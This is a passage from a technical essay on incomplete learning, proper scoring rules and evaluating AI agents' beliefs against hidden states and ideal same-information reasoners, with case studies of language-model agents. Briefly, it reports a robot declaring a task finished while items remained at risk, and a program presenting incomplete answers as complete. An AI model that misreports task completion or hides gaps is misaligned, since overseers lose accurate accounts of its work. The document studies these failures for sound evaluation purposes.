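An agent can fall into the trap even if it plans ahead. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, the economist Michael Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller's problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. Rothschild's seller sets prices to maximize profit over an infinite future, with later profits discounted, so it takes into account the value of what it will learn. It still has a positive probability of never identifying the best price. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence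 Control*, report that Rothschild called this "incomplete learning".

The risky option shows why. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much. Compared with the safe option, each attempt at the risky one gains 0.2 on average in the good world and loses 0.2 in the bad world. Consider an agent that is about to give up and could instead continue until failures get one further ahead, which takes T attempts (possibly infinitely many). Write g for the average of δᵀ in the good world and h for its average in the bad world. Continuing is worthwhile if

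b · (1 − g) > (1 − b) · (1 − h)

For δ = 0.9, g is about 0.345 and h about 0.805, so the agent should continue as long as its belief is above 0.23. The table gives the results for other discount factors, all with a starting belief of 0.6.

| Discount factor | Quits below a belief of | Belief when it quits | Agents that quit in the good world | Average attempts before quitting in the bad world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
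| 0 (looks one step ahead) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 18% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.4% | 12.5 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 quits when it has seen two more failures than successes. At that point, continuing has an expected gain of about 0.28 from the possibility that the world is good and an expected loss of about 0.31 from the possibility that it is bad. Quitting is therefore the better choice, even though it leaves 18% of agents in the good world permanently wrong. The same calculation applies to an agent that values all rounds equally but faces a 10% chance that the task will end after each one, so a low discount factor doesn't have to mean that the agent is shortsighted.

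More patience makes the error rarer, but the threshold stays above zero for every discount factor below 1, so a long enough run of failures will reach it. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) warns against applying this conclusion to agents that don't discount. It lists as a "myth" the general claim that the Gittins index rule, which scores each option and picks the highest, leads to incomplete learning. The claim holds with discounting, but Kelly proved in 1981 that the rule leads to complete learning without discounting.

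Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the question for a much wider class of problems. Under general conditions, an agent's beliefs converge to a limit that may or may not be concentrated on the truth. An agent that follows the optimal policy learns everything in only some of these problems.

Their follow-up, *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989), adds that an agent can follow a policy arbitrarily close to optimal and always learn every identifiable parameter, while other nearly optimal policies can lead to very different beliefs. The risky option gives an idea of why. If an agent with δ = 0.9 quits and then waits 50 rounds before trying the risky option again, discounting limits its total loss from all later attempts to about 0.01 in present value, even if it continues them for ever. So two agents can earn nearly the same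 discounted payoff although one learns the truth and the other never does.

### Prices that reveal nothing

Rothschild's seller had a finite list of prices. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, allowed any price in a range and found that incomplete learning could still happen under the optimal policy, even though the seller could make small price changes.

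Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, work out a similar case for a seller who considers only the next sale. A customer offered price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p if demand is sensitive to price, and 0.8 − 0.3p if it is less sensitive. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, a customer buys with probability 0.5 in both cases, so the seller learns nothing from the result. But 1 is also the most profitable price for a seller who gives the less sensitive demand a probability of 2/3, so a seller with that belief keeps charging 1 and never learns which case is true.

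The seller doesn't need to start with this belief to get stuck. Harrison and colleagues prove that in the linear case, the belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it. Suppose the seller starts at 1/2. If demand is in fact less sensitive, the belief can't reach 1 and always converges to 2/3. If demand is more sensitive, it converges either to 0, which is correct, or to 2/3. A Bayesian cannot expect its belief to move in a predictable direction, so the average final belief over both cases must equal the starting one:

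1/2 = 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · x · 2/3

where x is the probability of getting stuck when demand is more sensitive. This gives x = 1/2, so three quarters of these sellers never learn which demand they face. In simulations, the average seller had lost about 27 customers' worth of ideal profit after 500 customers, and the loss kept growing at a steady rate.

With a different pair of demand curves, the same kind of seller learns quickly. Its expected profit has two peaks, and as its belief passes 0.54, the most profitable price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The jump skips the uninformative price, 0.95, so the seller never charges it. This seller reasons no better than the first one, and it learns only because the shape of its profit curve happens to keep it away from that price.

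### Estimates that fit only the actions in use

Engineers face the same problem in closed-loop identification, where they estimate how a system works while a controller acts on it in response to what the system has done. *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) studies a controller for a system whose transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter α with finitely many possible values. The engineer decides in advance how the controller should act for each value. At each step, the controller finds the value that makes its history most probable and acts as if that value were correct.

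Borkar and Varaiya show that the estimate converges to some value α*, but α* can differ from the true value α₀. What it has to satisfy is

p(s′ | s, u; α*) = p(s′ | s, u; α₀)

where u is the action that a controller with the estimate α* takes in state s. The estimate has to predict correctly what happens under the actions that the controller goes on using. It can be completely wrong about all the others.

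This condition explains why only agents that are pessimistic about the risky option get stuck with a wrong estimate. An agent that estimates "bad" takes the safe option, which pays 0.5 in both worlds, so its observations match its estimate even if the world is good. An agent that estimates "good" takes the risky option and expects it to succeed 70% of the time. If the world is bad, the option will succeed only 30% of the time, and the agent will eventually drop its estimate.

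A controller of this kind is worse off than the Bayesian agent in that it keeps a single best guess and treats it as certain, whereas the Bayesian that quits still gives the good world a probability of 0.39. Keskin and Zeevi describe the controller's approach, called certainty equivalence, as optimizing "as if there is no estimation". They also show that small deliberate variations in the controller's actions can prevent incomplete learning, but similar fluctuations in the unknown parameter may not. Changes in the parameter only help if it drifts away from the uninformative point fast enough.

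### Self-confirming equilibrium

In game theory, a player's beliefs are often about what other players would do. A Nash equilibrium requires every player to respond optimally to correct beliefs about the others' strategies, including what they would do in situations that never come up. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-confirming equilibrium*, weaken this requirement. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players still respond optimally to their beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only about situations that arise in equilibrium play. A player can therefore hold a false belief about what would follow an action that nobody takes, and never see evidence against it.

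Their later article, *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), gives an example adapted from work by Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses between high and low redistribution, and citizens then decide whether to invest. Under high redistribution nobody invests, and the government's payoff is 1.5. The government thinks that nobody would invest under low redistribution either, which would give it a payoff of 1, so it keeps redistribution high. In fact citizens would invest under low redistribution, and the government's payoff would be 2. The government never finds this out because it only observes what happens under high redistribution, where its belief is correct.

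Fudenberg and Levine also measured how much money such beliefs cost people in laboratory games. They separate knowing losses, which players could recognize from the play they have seen, from unknowing losses, which players could discover only by trying something else. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who rejects a low offer knowingly gives up money. A proposer who offers more than necessary also loses money but can't tell, because they never see how the responder would have reacted to a lower offer. The proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses.

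### The price of continuing to explore

The simplest remedy is forced exploration, which makes the agent sometimes take an action it thinks is worse. The statistician Herbert Robbins proposed this for bandits in 1952, with the forced trials scheduled in advance. In the good world, an agent that has quit the risky option and is made to try it once more succeeds with probability 0.7. A success returns its belief to 0.6, and it then chooses the risky option again without being forced.

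In the bad world, each extra attempt loses 0.2 on average. An agent that makes one in 5% of rounds loses about 10 per thousand rounds indefinitely. If the attempts become rarer over time, like the random actions in the modified version of Chernoff's test, an agent that makes ten in the first thousand rounds loses about 2, plus any losses from further attempts that follow a lucky success. But an agent in the good world that has just had a bad run may then have to wait hundreds of rounds for its next extra attempt.

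An agent can do better by exploring only when it is close to getting stuck. Harrison and colleagues tested a seller that charges 0.50 whenever its belief is within 0.3 of the problematic 2/3, and otherwise charges the most profitable price. After 2,000 customers, it had lost only 4.1 customers' worth of ideal profit, while a seller that avoided all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one lost about 7. These methods require the seller to know which price is uninformative. The choice of experimental price also matters a great deal, since the seller lost about 144 when it experimented at a price of 1.

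Keskin and Zeevi propose a controller that uses only a limited amount of its history, rather than one that is forced to explore. An estimate based on fewer observations fluctuates more, so the actions that depend on it vary more. They prove that if the amount of history is chosen suitably, the controller avoids incomplete learning in a fairly wide class of problems.

Another approach is to give information a value of its own. The knowledge-gradient method scores each action by its immediate payoff plus the improvement in later decisions that one more observation is expected to bring. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) notes that this method can also suffer from incomplete learning. Suppose an agent has seen two more failures than successes from the risky option, so that its belief is 0.22. One success would raise the belief only to 0.39, which is still below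 0.5, and the agent would take the safe option anyway. The method therefore gives a single observation no value, although several successes in a row would change the agent's decision. However patient such an agent is, it gives up by this point, so at least 18% of agents in the good world get stuck. The paper proposes a method that randomizes its choices, and proves that the remaining uncertainty goes to zero under that method.

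Patience helps correct a pessimistic belief about a new policy only if it is enough to make the agent try that policy. Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent choosing between a familiar policy and a new one, and measured the discounted share of time it spent on the better of the two. When the agent expected the new policy to succeed 40% of the time and the true rate was 60%, this share was 0 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.51 with a discount factor of 0.9. When it expected 25% and the true rate was 75%, it never tried the new policy with either discount factor. The larger error was harder to correct because it made the agent expect a greater loss from the first attempt.

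Patience doesn't give an agent a reason to experiment when only others would benefit. In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), a different agent makes each choice after seeing the results of all the earlier ones, like customers who read reviews before buying. Someone who chooses only once has no selfish reason to try an option that looks worse, even if everyone who comes later would gain from the result.

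An experiment can also be too small to correct the belief. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency recommends that two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investors put all their money into the other. In the agency's data, the country without monopolies then has a total welfare of 0, and the country with them has at least 3. Each refusal by a single country therefore adds evidence for the agency's mistaken belief that countries do better with monopolies. If both countries refused at once, the investors would have no better alternative, and each country would have a welfare of 4.

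## What a score against the hidden state measures

In the example of the safe and risky options, every agent that gives up the risky one ends up correctly believing that the world is good with probability 0.39. Suppose an evaluator looks up which world each agent is in and gives it a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to the truth. An uninformed guess of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 in either world. An agent in the good world does worse than that, with 0.94, and an agent in the bad world does better, with 0.50, even though both hold the same belief for equally good reasons.

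Hidden-state evaluation means scoring a belief or a decision against the true state, which the evaluator can read but the agent cannot. It is convenient because a simulator or game program already stores the state, so nobody has to work out what the agent should have believed. Averaging over many episodes evens out luck. In the example, the average penalty over all the agents that quit is 0.67, and no agent with the same evidence could do better. But an agent that has much better evidence and reasons badly could also average 0.67, so an evaluator who knows only the average can't tell which kind of agent produced it.

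### Four ways to score a belief

Top-choice accuracy is the share of episodes in which the agent considers the true state most likely. An evaluator can also average the probability that the agent assigned to the true state. The log loss is the penalty −ln p used above. For two states, the Brier score is (b − y)², where b is the agent's probability for one of them and y is 1 if that state is true and 0 otherwise. For more states, the usual version adds up the squared differences over all of them. This version ranges from 0 to 2, and some researchers use half of it, as Kull and Flach note in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (2015).

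A good scoring rule should give an agent its best average score when its belief is exactly what the evidence supports. Let q be the distribution of the state given the evidence, and L(b, s) the penalty for belief b when the state is s. The rule is proper if

Σₛ q(s) · L(q, s) ≤ Σₛ q(s) · L(b, s)

for every b and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when b = q. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount that Brier proposed his score in 1950 so that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" it. McCarthy, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the general condition in 1956. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper.

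The average probability on the true state is not proper. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem listens once, so that the reference posterior for the door it heard is 0.85. If it claims a probability c for that door, its average probability on the true door is

0.85c + 0.15(1 − c) = 0.15 + 0.7c

which is largest at c = 1. An honest 85% gets 0.745 and an unjustified 99% gets 0.843, so exaggerating always helps.

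Accuracy neither rewards nor penalizes exaggeration. The agents that claim 85% and 99% favor the same door, so both are right 85% of the time. In Brehmer and Gneiting's terms, the zero-one score behind accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. But exaggeration can lead to worse actions, because the agent that claims 99% will open the other door after a single report, when it should listen again.

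Accuracy is also a poor guide to what an agent can learn from repeated observations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) study a robot that has to infer a person's goal by combining repeated outputs from a decoder that reads brain signals. In a simulation with four goals, they constructed five decoders that were all right 50% of the time but differed in which goals they confused. Over 600 steps, the robot's extra loss compared with a robot that knew the goal ranged from 22.7 to 162.6, depending on the decoder. If two goals produce the same distribution of outputs, the robot can't tell them apart, and the loss grows for as long as the task lasts, even if the decoder is right 90% of the time overall.

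They report a similar result for two decoders of real brain recordings, which had the same validation accuracy (20 of 57 trials) but costs that differed by a factor of 9.6. On new data, however, the two decoders were right 48.3% and 34.7% of the time, so their equal accuracies may have been an accident of a small sample, which weakens the comparison.

### Splitting the score into two parts

Consider all the episodes in which an agent has a particular history. If the reference posterior uses the right prior and model, the true state is s in a fraction b*(s) of them. The agent's average log loss in these episodes is therefore −Σₛ b*(s) · ln b(s). Adding and subtracting Σₛ b*(s) · ln b*(s) gives

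−Σₛ b*(s) · ln b(s) = −Σₛ b*(s) · ln b*(s) + Σₛ b*(s) · ln [b*(s) / b(s)]

or, in the usual notation,

expected log loss = H(b*) + KL(b*‖b)

The observation limit, H(b*), is the entropy of the reference posterior. It depends on what the agent observed but not on the belief it formed. The belief error, KL(b*‖b), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the held belief from the reference posterior, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Averaging both sides over all histories gives the same split for a whole test.

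The corresponding result for the Brier score with two states is

expected Brier score = b*(1 − b*) + (b − b*)²

This follows from taking the expected value of the agent's penalty, which is (1 − b)² with probability b* and b² with probability 1 − b*. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that every proper scoring rule splits this way, each with its own version of entropy and divergence. Their setting is a classifier that predicts a label from features. For an agent, the features are its history and the label is the hidden state.

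Their theorem requires the prediction to depend only on the information that the evaluator compares it with. An agent meets this condition because it can predict only from its history. The evaluator must also draw the states from the stated prior, and this condition is easier to violate. Suppose the agent is told that the tiger is on the left in 80% of episodes, and never listens. Its belief of 0.8 is correct, and its expected log loss should be 0.50. If the evaluator puts the tiger on the left in only half of the episodes, the expected loss will be 0.92, and the extra 0.42 comes from the evaluator's mistake.

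The table gives the expected scores of four agents in the tiger problem, with a prior of 0.5 and listening that is right 85% of the time. The last two columns add up to the log loss, apart from rounding.

| Agent | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Observation limit | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never listens, says 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Listens once, still says 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.423 | 0.270 |
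| Listens once, says 85% | 85% | 0.128 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0 |
| Listens once, says 99% | 85% | 0.147 | 0.699 | 0.423 | 0.277 |

The agent that never listens and the one that says 99% have almost the same log loss, 0.693 and 0.699. The first makes no error in reasoning, and all of its loss comes from missing evidence. The second has evidence that would have brought its loss down to 0.423, but it overstates how strong that evidence is. The two agents need different changes to improve, and the log loss alone doesn't show which change each one needs.

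The Brier score also separates the two agents widely, at 0.250 and 0.147, but ranks them in the opposite order. Both rules are strictly proper, so both give the best score to the reference posterior. But as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, proper rules can disagree about which of two *imperfect* forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, adds that the ranking of miscalibrated forecasters is uncertain even if one has all the information the other has, as is the case here. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. An agent that is certain and wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss. The heavier penalty may be appropriate if opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100.

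### Calibration and grouping loss

An agent is calibrated if the states it gives a probability of 70% are the true state 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a popular test because an evaluator can check it from the agent's beliefs and the true states, without knowing what evidence the agent had. But an agent can pass without using any evidence. The agent that listens and still gives each door 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the tiger is behind each door half the time. Bröcker makes the same point about weather forecasts, where always giving the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated but not very informative.

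The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score in 1973 that deals with part of this problem. Let r be the overall frequency of a state, and let c be its frequency among the occasions on which the agent states a particular probability b. Then

expected Brier score = r(1 − r) − E(c − r)² + E(b − c)²

where E is the average over all occasions. Murphy called r(1 − r) the uncertainty, E(c − r)² the resolution, and E(b − c)² the reliability, although a larger value of the last means that the forecast is less reliable. Bröcker extends the decomposition to all strictly proper scores and any finite number of states. For the tiger, the uncertainty is 0.25. The agent that always says 50% has a resolution of zero. The agents that say 85% and 99% both have a resolution of 0.1225, because their two answers separate the episodes equally well, and the one that says 99% also has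 a penalty of 0.0196 for miscalibration.

Murphy's decomposition shows that the agent that always says 50% provides no information, but not whether it had any to provide. Kull and Flach compare the agent with the best possible use of its evidence instead. In the notation used here, their decomposition is

expected Brier score = E(b − c)² + E(c − b*)² + E[b*(1 − b*)]

They call E(b − c)² the calibration loss, E(c − b*)² the grouping loss and E[b*(1 − b*)] the irreducible loss. The irreducible loss is the observation limit, and the calibration and grouping losses add up to the belief error. Grouping loss arises when an agent gives the same answer after histories that justify different answers. The agent that listens and still says 50% gives the same answer after a report of "left" as after a report of "right", so its whole belief error of 0.1225 is grouping loss.

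A less obvious example is an agent that listens twice but remembers only the last report. It says 85% for the door it heard last, and it is right 85% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the correct belief is 97% if the two reports agree and 50% if they disagree. The agent's expected log loss is 0.423, of which 0.278 is the observation limit and 0.145 is grouping loss. Its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because even a perfect reasoner has to guess when the reports disagree, and so is right only 85% of the time after two reports.

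Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, warn that a model can have perfect calibration and the best possible accuracy but still give wrong probabilities. In their example, a cancer test gives a group of people a risk of 60%, and 60% of them do have cancer. But the group might consist of some people who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. They also point out that a perfect model of a noisy problem and a poor model of an easy one can both have a Brier score of 0.15.

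The two kinds of belief error need different remedies. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that relabeling an agent's answers can remove its calibration loss but not its grouping loss. If we read every "99%" from the overconfident agent as "85%", its belief error disappears. Relabeling doesn't help with the forgetful agent, because it reports "85%" both when it should be nearly sure and when it should have no idea.

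### One episode, and different evidence

The overconfident agent, which says 99%, scores better in most episodes than the calibrated agent, which says 85%. When the report is right, which happens 85% of the time, the overconfident agent's log loss is 0.01 and the calibrated agent's is 0.16. When the report is wrong, their losses are 4.61 and 1.90. If both agents hear the same reports for ten episodes, there is a 20% chance that the overconfident one has the better average score, because that is the chance that no report is wrong. The expected difference between their averages reaches twice its standard error after about 55 episodes.

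Scoring more steps within an episode does not replace running more episodes. If the tiger stays behind the same door for 30 steps and the agent is confidently wrong about it throughout, an evaluator who scores every step records 30 mistakes that may all come from one misleading report.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to compare two forecasters, which is to average their scores on the same cases, such as the same days for weather forecasters. Agents that choose their own observations can start from the same hidden state and still end up with different evidence, so the worse reasoner can get the better score. Suppose one agent listens twice, then says 50% if the reports disagree and an exaggerated 99.9% if they agree. Its expected log loss is 0.333, of which 0.055 is belief error. An agent that listens once and reasons perfectly has a higher expected loss, 0.423. The exaggerating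 agent's beliefs are closer to the truth because it collected more evidence, and its score doesn't show that it handles evidence well.

### What an evaluator can conclude without the reference posterior

In the tiger problem, computing b* takes one line of arithmetic. In many tests of language models nobody has computed it, so the evaluator knows the total score but not how it splits, though they can still draw some conclusions.

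On average, the reference posterior scores at least as well as any rule that uses only what the agent knows, so the loss of any such rule is an upper bound on the observation limit. If an agent's loss is higher than the rule's, its belief error is at least the difference. The agent that says 99% has a log loss of 0.699, and always saying 50% gives 0.693, so at least 0.006 of the agent's loss is belief error. The actual belief error is much larger, at 0.277, but the lower bound can be calculated without knowing how reliable listening is.

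Calibration is another test. An agent whose beliefs equal the reference posterior is calibrated on any set of occasions selected using only the agent's history, including the occasions on which it chooses to act. If it reports 80% confidence but is right half the time on such a set, its beliefs are wrong. It may have processed the evidence badly or started from a bad prior or model, and calibration doesn't distinguish between these.

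An evaluator can also look for grouping loss by splitting up the occasions on which the agent gave the same answer. For the forgetful agent, we could sort the episodes in which it said "85% left" into two groups according to the earlier report. The tiger is on the left in 97% of one group and 50% of the other. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this kind of split to estimate a lower bound on a model's grouping loss, correcting for biases from small groups and from lumping similar probabilities together. They found grouping loss in several image and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data.

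### A hidden piece in chess

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had language models play a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. The opponent was always the same simple program. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated probabilities for which of the opponent's pieces was royal, and the software recorded which piece it actually was.

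Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being royal. Only one was, out of 22 captures in the first batch of games and 40 in the second, and it came in the second batch. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, at least 31 of the 62 would have been royal on average. Joshi cautions that captured pieces are not a random sample, because a piece that is open to capture is less likely to be royal. A uniform guess over all pieces is therefore an imperfect baseline. But this doesn't justify the model's high probabilities, because it had access to the board when it gave them.

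The low number of correct captures doesn't show that a better reasoner would have found the royal piece. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, none of the predictors that Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. When a transfer has happened, the board position helps predict which piece received the royal status, and a predictor's three best guesses include the right piece 83% of the time. But the position doesn't reveal when a transfer happens, because the opponent's timing is close to random. The observation limit is therefore probably high, although the failure of several predictors doesn't prove this. If it is high, the model should have spread its probability over many pieces, and its mistake was being too confident.

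Joshi also scored the probabilities the model stated on every turn, whether or not it captured anything. Once a transfer could have happened, the model's Brier score was worse than that of a uniform guess by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. The model can count the opponent's pieces, so its belief error is at least this large. An earlier analysis found no difference because it included the opening turns. The king is certain to be the royal piece in those turns, so the observation limit is zero and a model that has read the rules easily beats a uniform guess.

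Some of Joshi's interpretation is less secure. Over 98% of the gap between the model and a uniform guess at the moment of capture came from the high-confidence captures, and Joshi takes this as evidence against general overconfidence. But the Brier score would produce much of this pattern anyway, since a probability of 0.7 on the wrong piece adds 0.49 to the score and a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.01. An unrelated benchmark had also ranked this model the worst calibrated of fifteen. Larger models did better, but this result rests on few captures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8, which is compatible with both good calibration and serious overconfidence.

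In one game, the model gave a 70% probability to the opponent's royal piece being on one square, 20% to another, and 0% to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and this turned out to be the royal piece. An evaluator who looks only at results would record a win, but the log loss of the model's belief was infinite because it had given the true square zero probability.

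### A household robot's beliefs

*Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefAct, in which a language model controls a simulated household robot. The model writes questions about what it can't see and assigns probabilities to possible answers. In one task, one of three storage spots loses items whenever the robot isn't looking, and the robot doesn't know which. The researchers sorted the model's answers into categories and compared them with the simulator's hidden state. They used the Brier score that ranges from 0 to 2, on which a uniform guess among k answers gets 1 − 1/k. The last column counts rounds after the first relevant evidence.

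| What is hidden | Brier score | Uniform guess | Wrong when at least 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which storage spot loses items | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 of 134 |
| Which meal the foods are for | 0.37 | 0.86 | 180 of 767 |
| How to divide foods between two places | 1.09 | 0.80 | 113 of 200 |
| Which items a helper will deliver | 1.22 | 0.91 | 54 of 82 |
| Where a visitor moves things | 0.91 | 0.75 | 45 of 69 |
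| What makes a housemate act | 0.90 | 0.75 | 66 of 205 |

On the last four tasks, BeliefAct did worse than a uniform guess, by between 0.15 and 0.31. Unlike the chess model, it had to think of the possible answers itself, so these differences aren't necessarily minimums for its belief error. In the task with the helper, the true answer was among its hypotheses in only 26% of rounds before the first relevant evidence. An agent gives zero probability to an answer it hasn't thought of, however sensibly it weighs the others, so the scores combine the failure to think of the true answer with any failure to update.

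The confident errors don't depend on the uniform baseline. If beliefs were correct, at most 20% of answers held with a probability of at least 0.8 would be wrong on average. On these four tasks, 32% to 66% were wrong. For the meals, 23% were wrong, which is too close to 20% to support a conclusion, because the excess is about 27 rounds and a single average episode contributed that many.

Li and colleagues also report that the average probability assigned to the true answer rose from 0.25 to 0.40 after relevant evidence arrived. This average is not a proper score, and it can rise with confidence alone, without judgment improving. But the share of rounds in which the top answer was correct also rose, from 21% to 44%, so the evidence moved the beliefs in the right direction.

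The storage task has no confident errors, yet all of BeliefAct's failures on tasks with outside changes occurred there. In 10 of 30 episodes, the robot announced that it was finished while items were still at risk. In nine of these, it had not given any spot a probability above 0.5, so it stopped while it was still uncertain. Stopping then was a bad decision, which a score of the robot's beliefs doesn't count.

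In five of the nine, the robot had also lowered the probability of the spot that was really losing items after watching the items there stay put. An agent that knows items disappear only out of sight should not change its odds after this observation, because it is equally likely whichever spot is the bad one. An evaluator can tell this without computing the rest of the reference posterior.

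## Comparing the agent with a reasoner that saw the same observations

The robot's mistake about the storage spots was easy to find because the observation should not have changed its odds at all. To measure other mistakes, an evaluator has to know how much a belief should have changed. The evaluator can learn this from a same-information reference, which is an ideal reasoner or planner that receives exactly what the agent received.

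### Building the reference

The evaluator begins by stating a prior over the hidden states, the probabilities with which actions change the state, and the observation channel. A Bayes filter then goes through the agent's history and applies the prediction and correction steps to each action and observation in turn. This gives b* after every observation, and the evaluator compares it with the belief the agent held at that moment. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

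TV(b, b*) = ½ · Σₛ |b(s) − b*(s)|

which is the amount of probability the agent would have to move between states to match the reference. It is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that have no possible state in common.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is behind the left door, then hears "left", "left" and "right". All the probabilities in the table are also for the left door.

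| Report | Reference posterior | Agent's belief | Distance | Correct update from the agent's previous belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| "left" | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| "right" | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The distance is largest after the third report, but the agent made its mistake at the second. A report of "right" should lower a belief of 0.90 to 0.61, so the agent's last update was almost perfect. The evaluator should therefore also run the filter for one step from the agent's own previous belief to find out where the reasoning went wrong.

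To assess decisions as well as beliefs, the evaluator adds a planner that chooses the action with the highest expected reward under b*. Suppose the agent has one action left after these three reports, opens the right-hand door and finds the reward. The agent was lucky, because at the reference posterior of 0.85, opening that door had an expected reward 5.5 lower than listening.

The planner here evaluates the agent's action given the agent's own history. If the planner plays the whole episode itself, it may listen when the agent opened a door, and the two will then have different evidence. "The same information" can therefore mean the same history or only the same opportunities to observe. These are equivalent when observations don't depend on actions.

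### Two oracles for one agent

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two references and explains why both are needed. It studies agents that act on facts remembered from earlier sessions, such as a customer's address. Some of these facts are out of date. Before an action with consequences, a program called a gate decides whether to go ahead, check first, or decline.

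Each test case lets an agent build up a memory, then either secretly changes something in the simulated world or changes nothing. One oracle reads the hidden state and lists which remembered facts are wrong. The other is an exact planner that has only the information available to the gate, including each check's reliability and resource use.

Their argument for the planner is that, before the first check, a case in which nothing has changed looks the same to the agent as one in which one important fact has changed, so any agent must treat the two alike at that point. An evaluator who marks the agent against the true state will therefore count it as wrong in one of the two cases, whatever it does.

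Comparing an agent with an oracle that sees the true state can greatly overstate the agent's mistakes. Suppose a stored address is wrong 20% of the time, shipping to a wrong address costs 10, declining to ship costs 4, and a perfectly reliable check costs 1. The oracle ships when the address is right and declines when it is wrong, for an average cost of 0.8. Without seeing the state, the best policy is to check every time and ship only if the address is right, which costs 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 on average. An agent that always ships without checking has an average cost of 2. This is 1.2 more than the oracle's, but only 0.2 of the difference is due to the agent's failure to check. The other 1.0 is due to not seeing the state, and even the best policy incurs it.

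Wang and colleagues measured the gate's regret against the exact planner in 2,000 constructed cases with several facts and several possible checks. Their score adds the loss from the decision to a weighted penalty for checking, so lower scores are better. The planner scored 0.381, a gate that looks one check ahead scored 0.424, and a gate that fixes its checks in advance scored 0.455. Much of the difference came from checks that are useful only in combination. The planner used more than one check in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for the gate that looks one check ahead.

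The planner also let through slightly more harmful actions than that gate, 1.7% against 1.2%, but did about a third less checking. The planner minimizes the combined score, so it can do worse than the gate on one part. To find out which agent does the least harm, an evaluator would need a planner with a different objective.

In a larger test on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, the full version of the gate matched the exact planner on every reported measure. Wang and colleagues caution that this is agreement within their model of the problem, because the planner uses the gate's beliefs and its list of the facts that an action depends on. If the list leaves out a fact, neither the gate nor the planner will check it, and the gate will have zero regret even if the action does harm. In a separate test with unfamiliar kinds of data, the list contained 92% of the critical facts, and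 the gate let through harmful actions in 15% of cases. Zero regret against this planner therefore shows that the gate acts well on its beliefs, but the beliefs still need testing.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same idea to documents that an agent has no permission to open. In one of the 72 tasks, an agent has to say whether an acquisition should go ahead. The documents it can read support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. The benchmark stores both the answer that follows from all the documents and the answer that follows from the permitted ones.

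An agent can't know what the annex contains, but it can know that something is missing, because it can read in one of the permitted documents that restricted material was excluded. Where the rules allow a partial answer, Tallam scores the agent against the answer from the permitted documents. Where they don't, as in this task, the correct response is to give no answer and report the gap. A simple program that always answered from the permitted documents got between 58% and 67% of the answer score, even though it never mentioned a gap and so presented every incomplete answer as complete.

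### A supply chain with six hidden processes

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) carry out the whole construction, with a filter and a planner, for a task that language models find hard. The model runs the import desk of an electronics company for 26 simulated weeks. Each week it reads a dashboard, orders stock and writes down its reasons. Goods sent through the Suez Canal cost about $4 a unit to ship and take three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week. Every unit of demand the company can't meet costs $20, and every unit in storage or in transit costs $1 a week, so ordering too little or too much can lose money.

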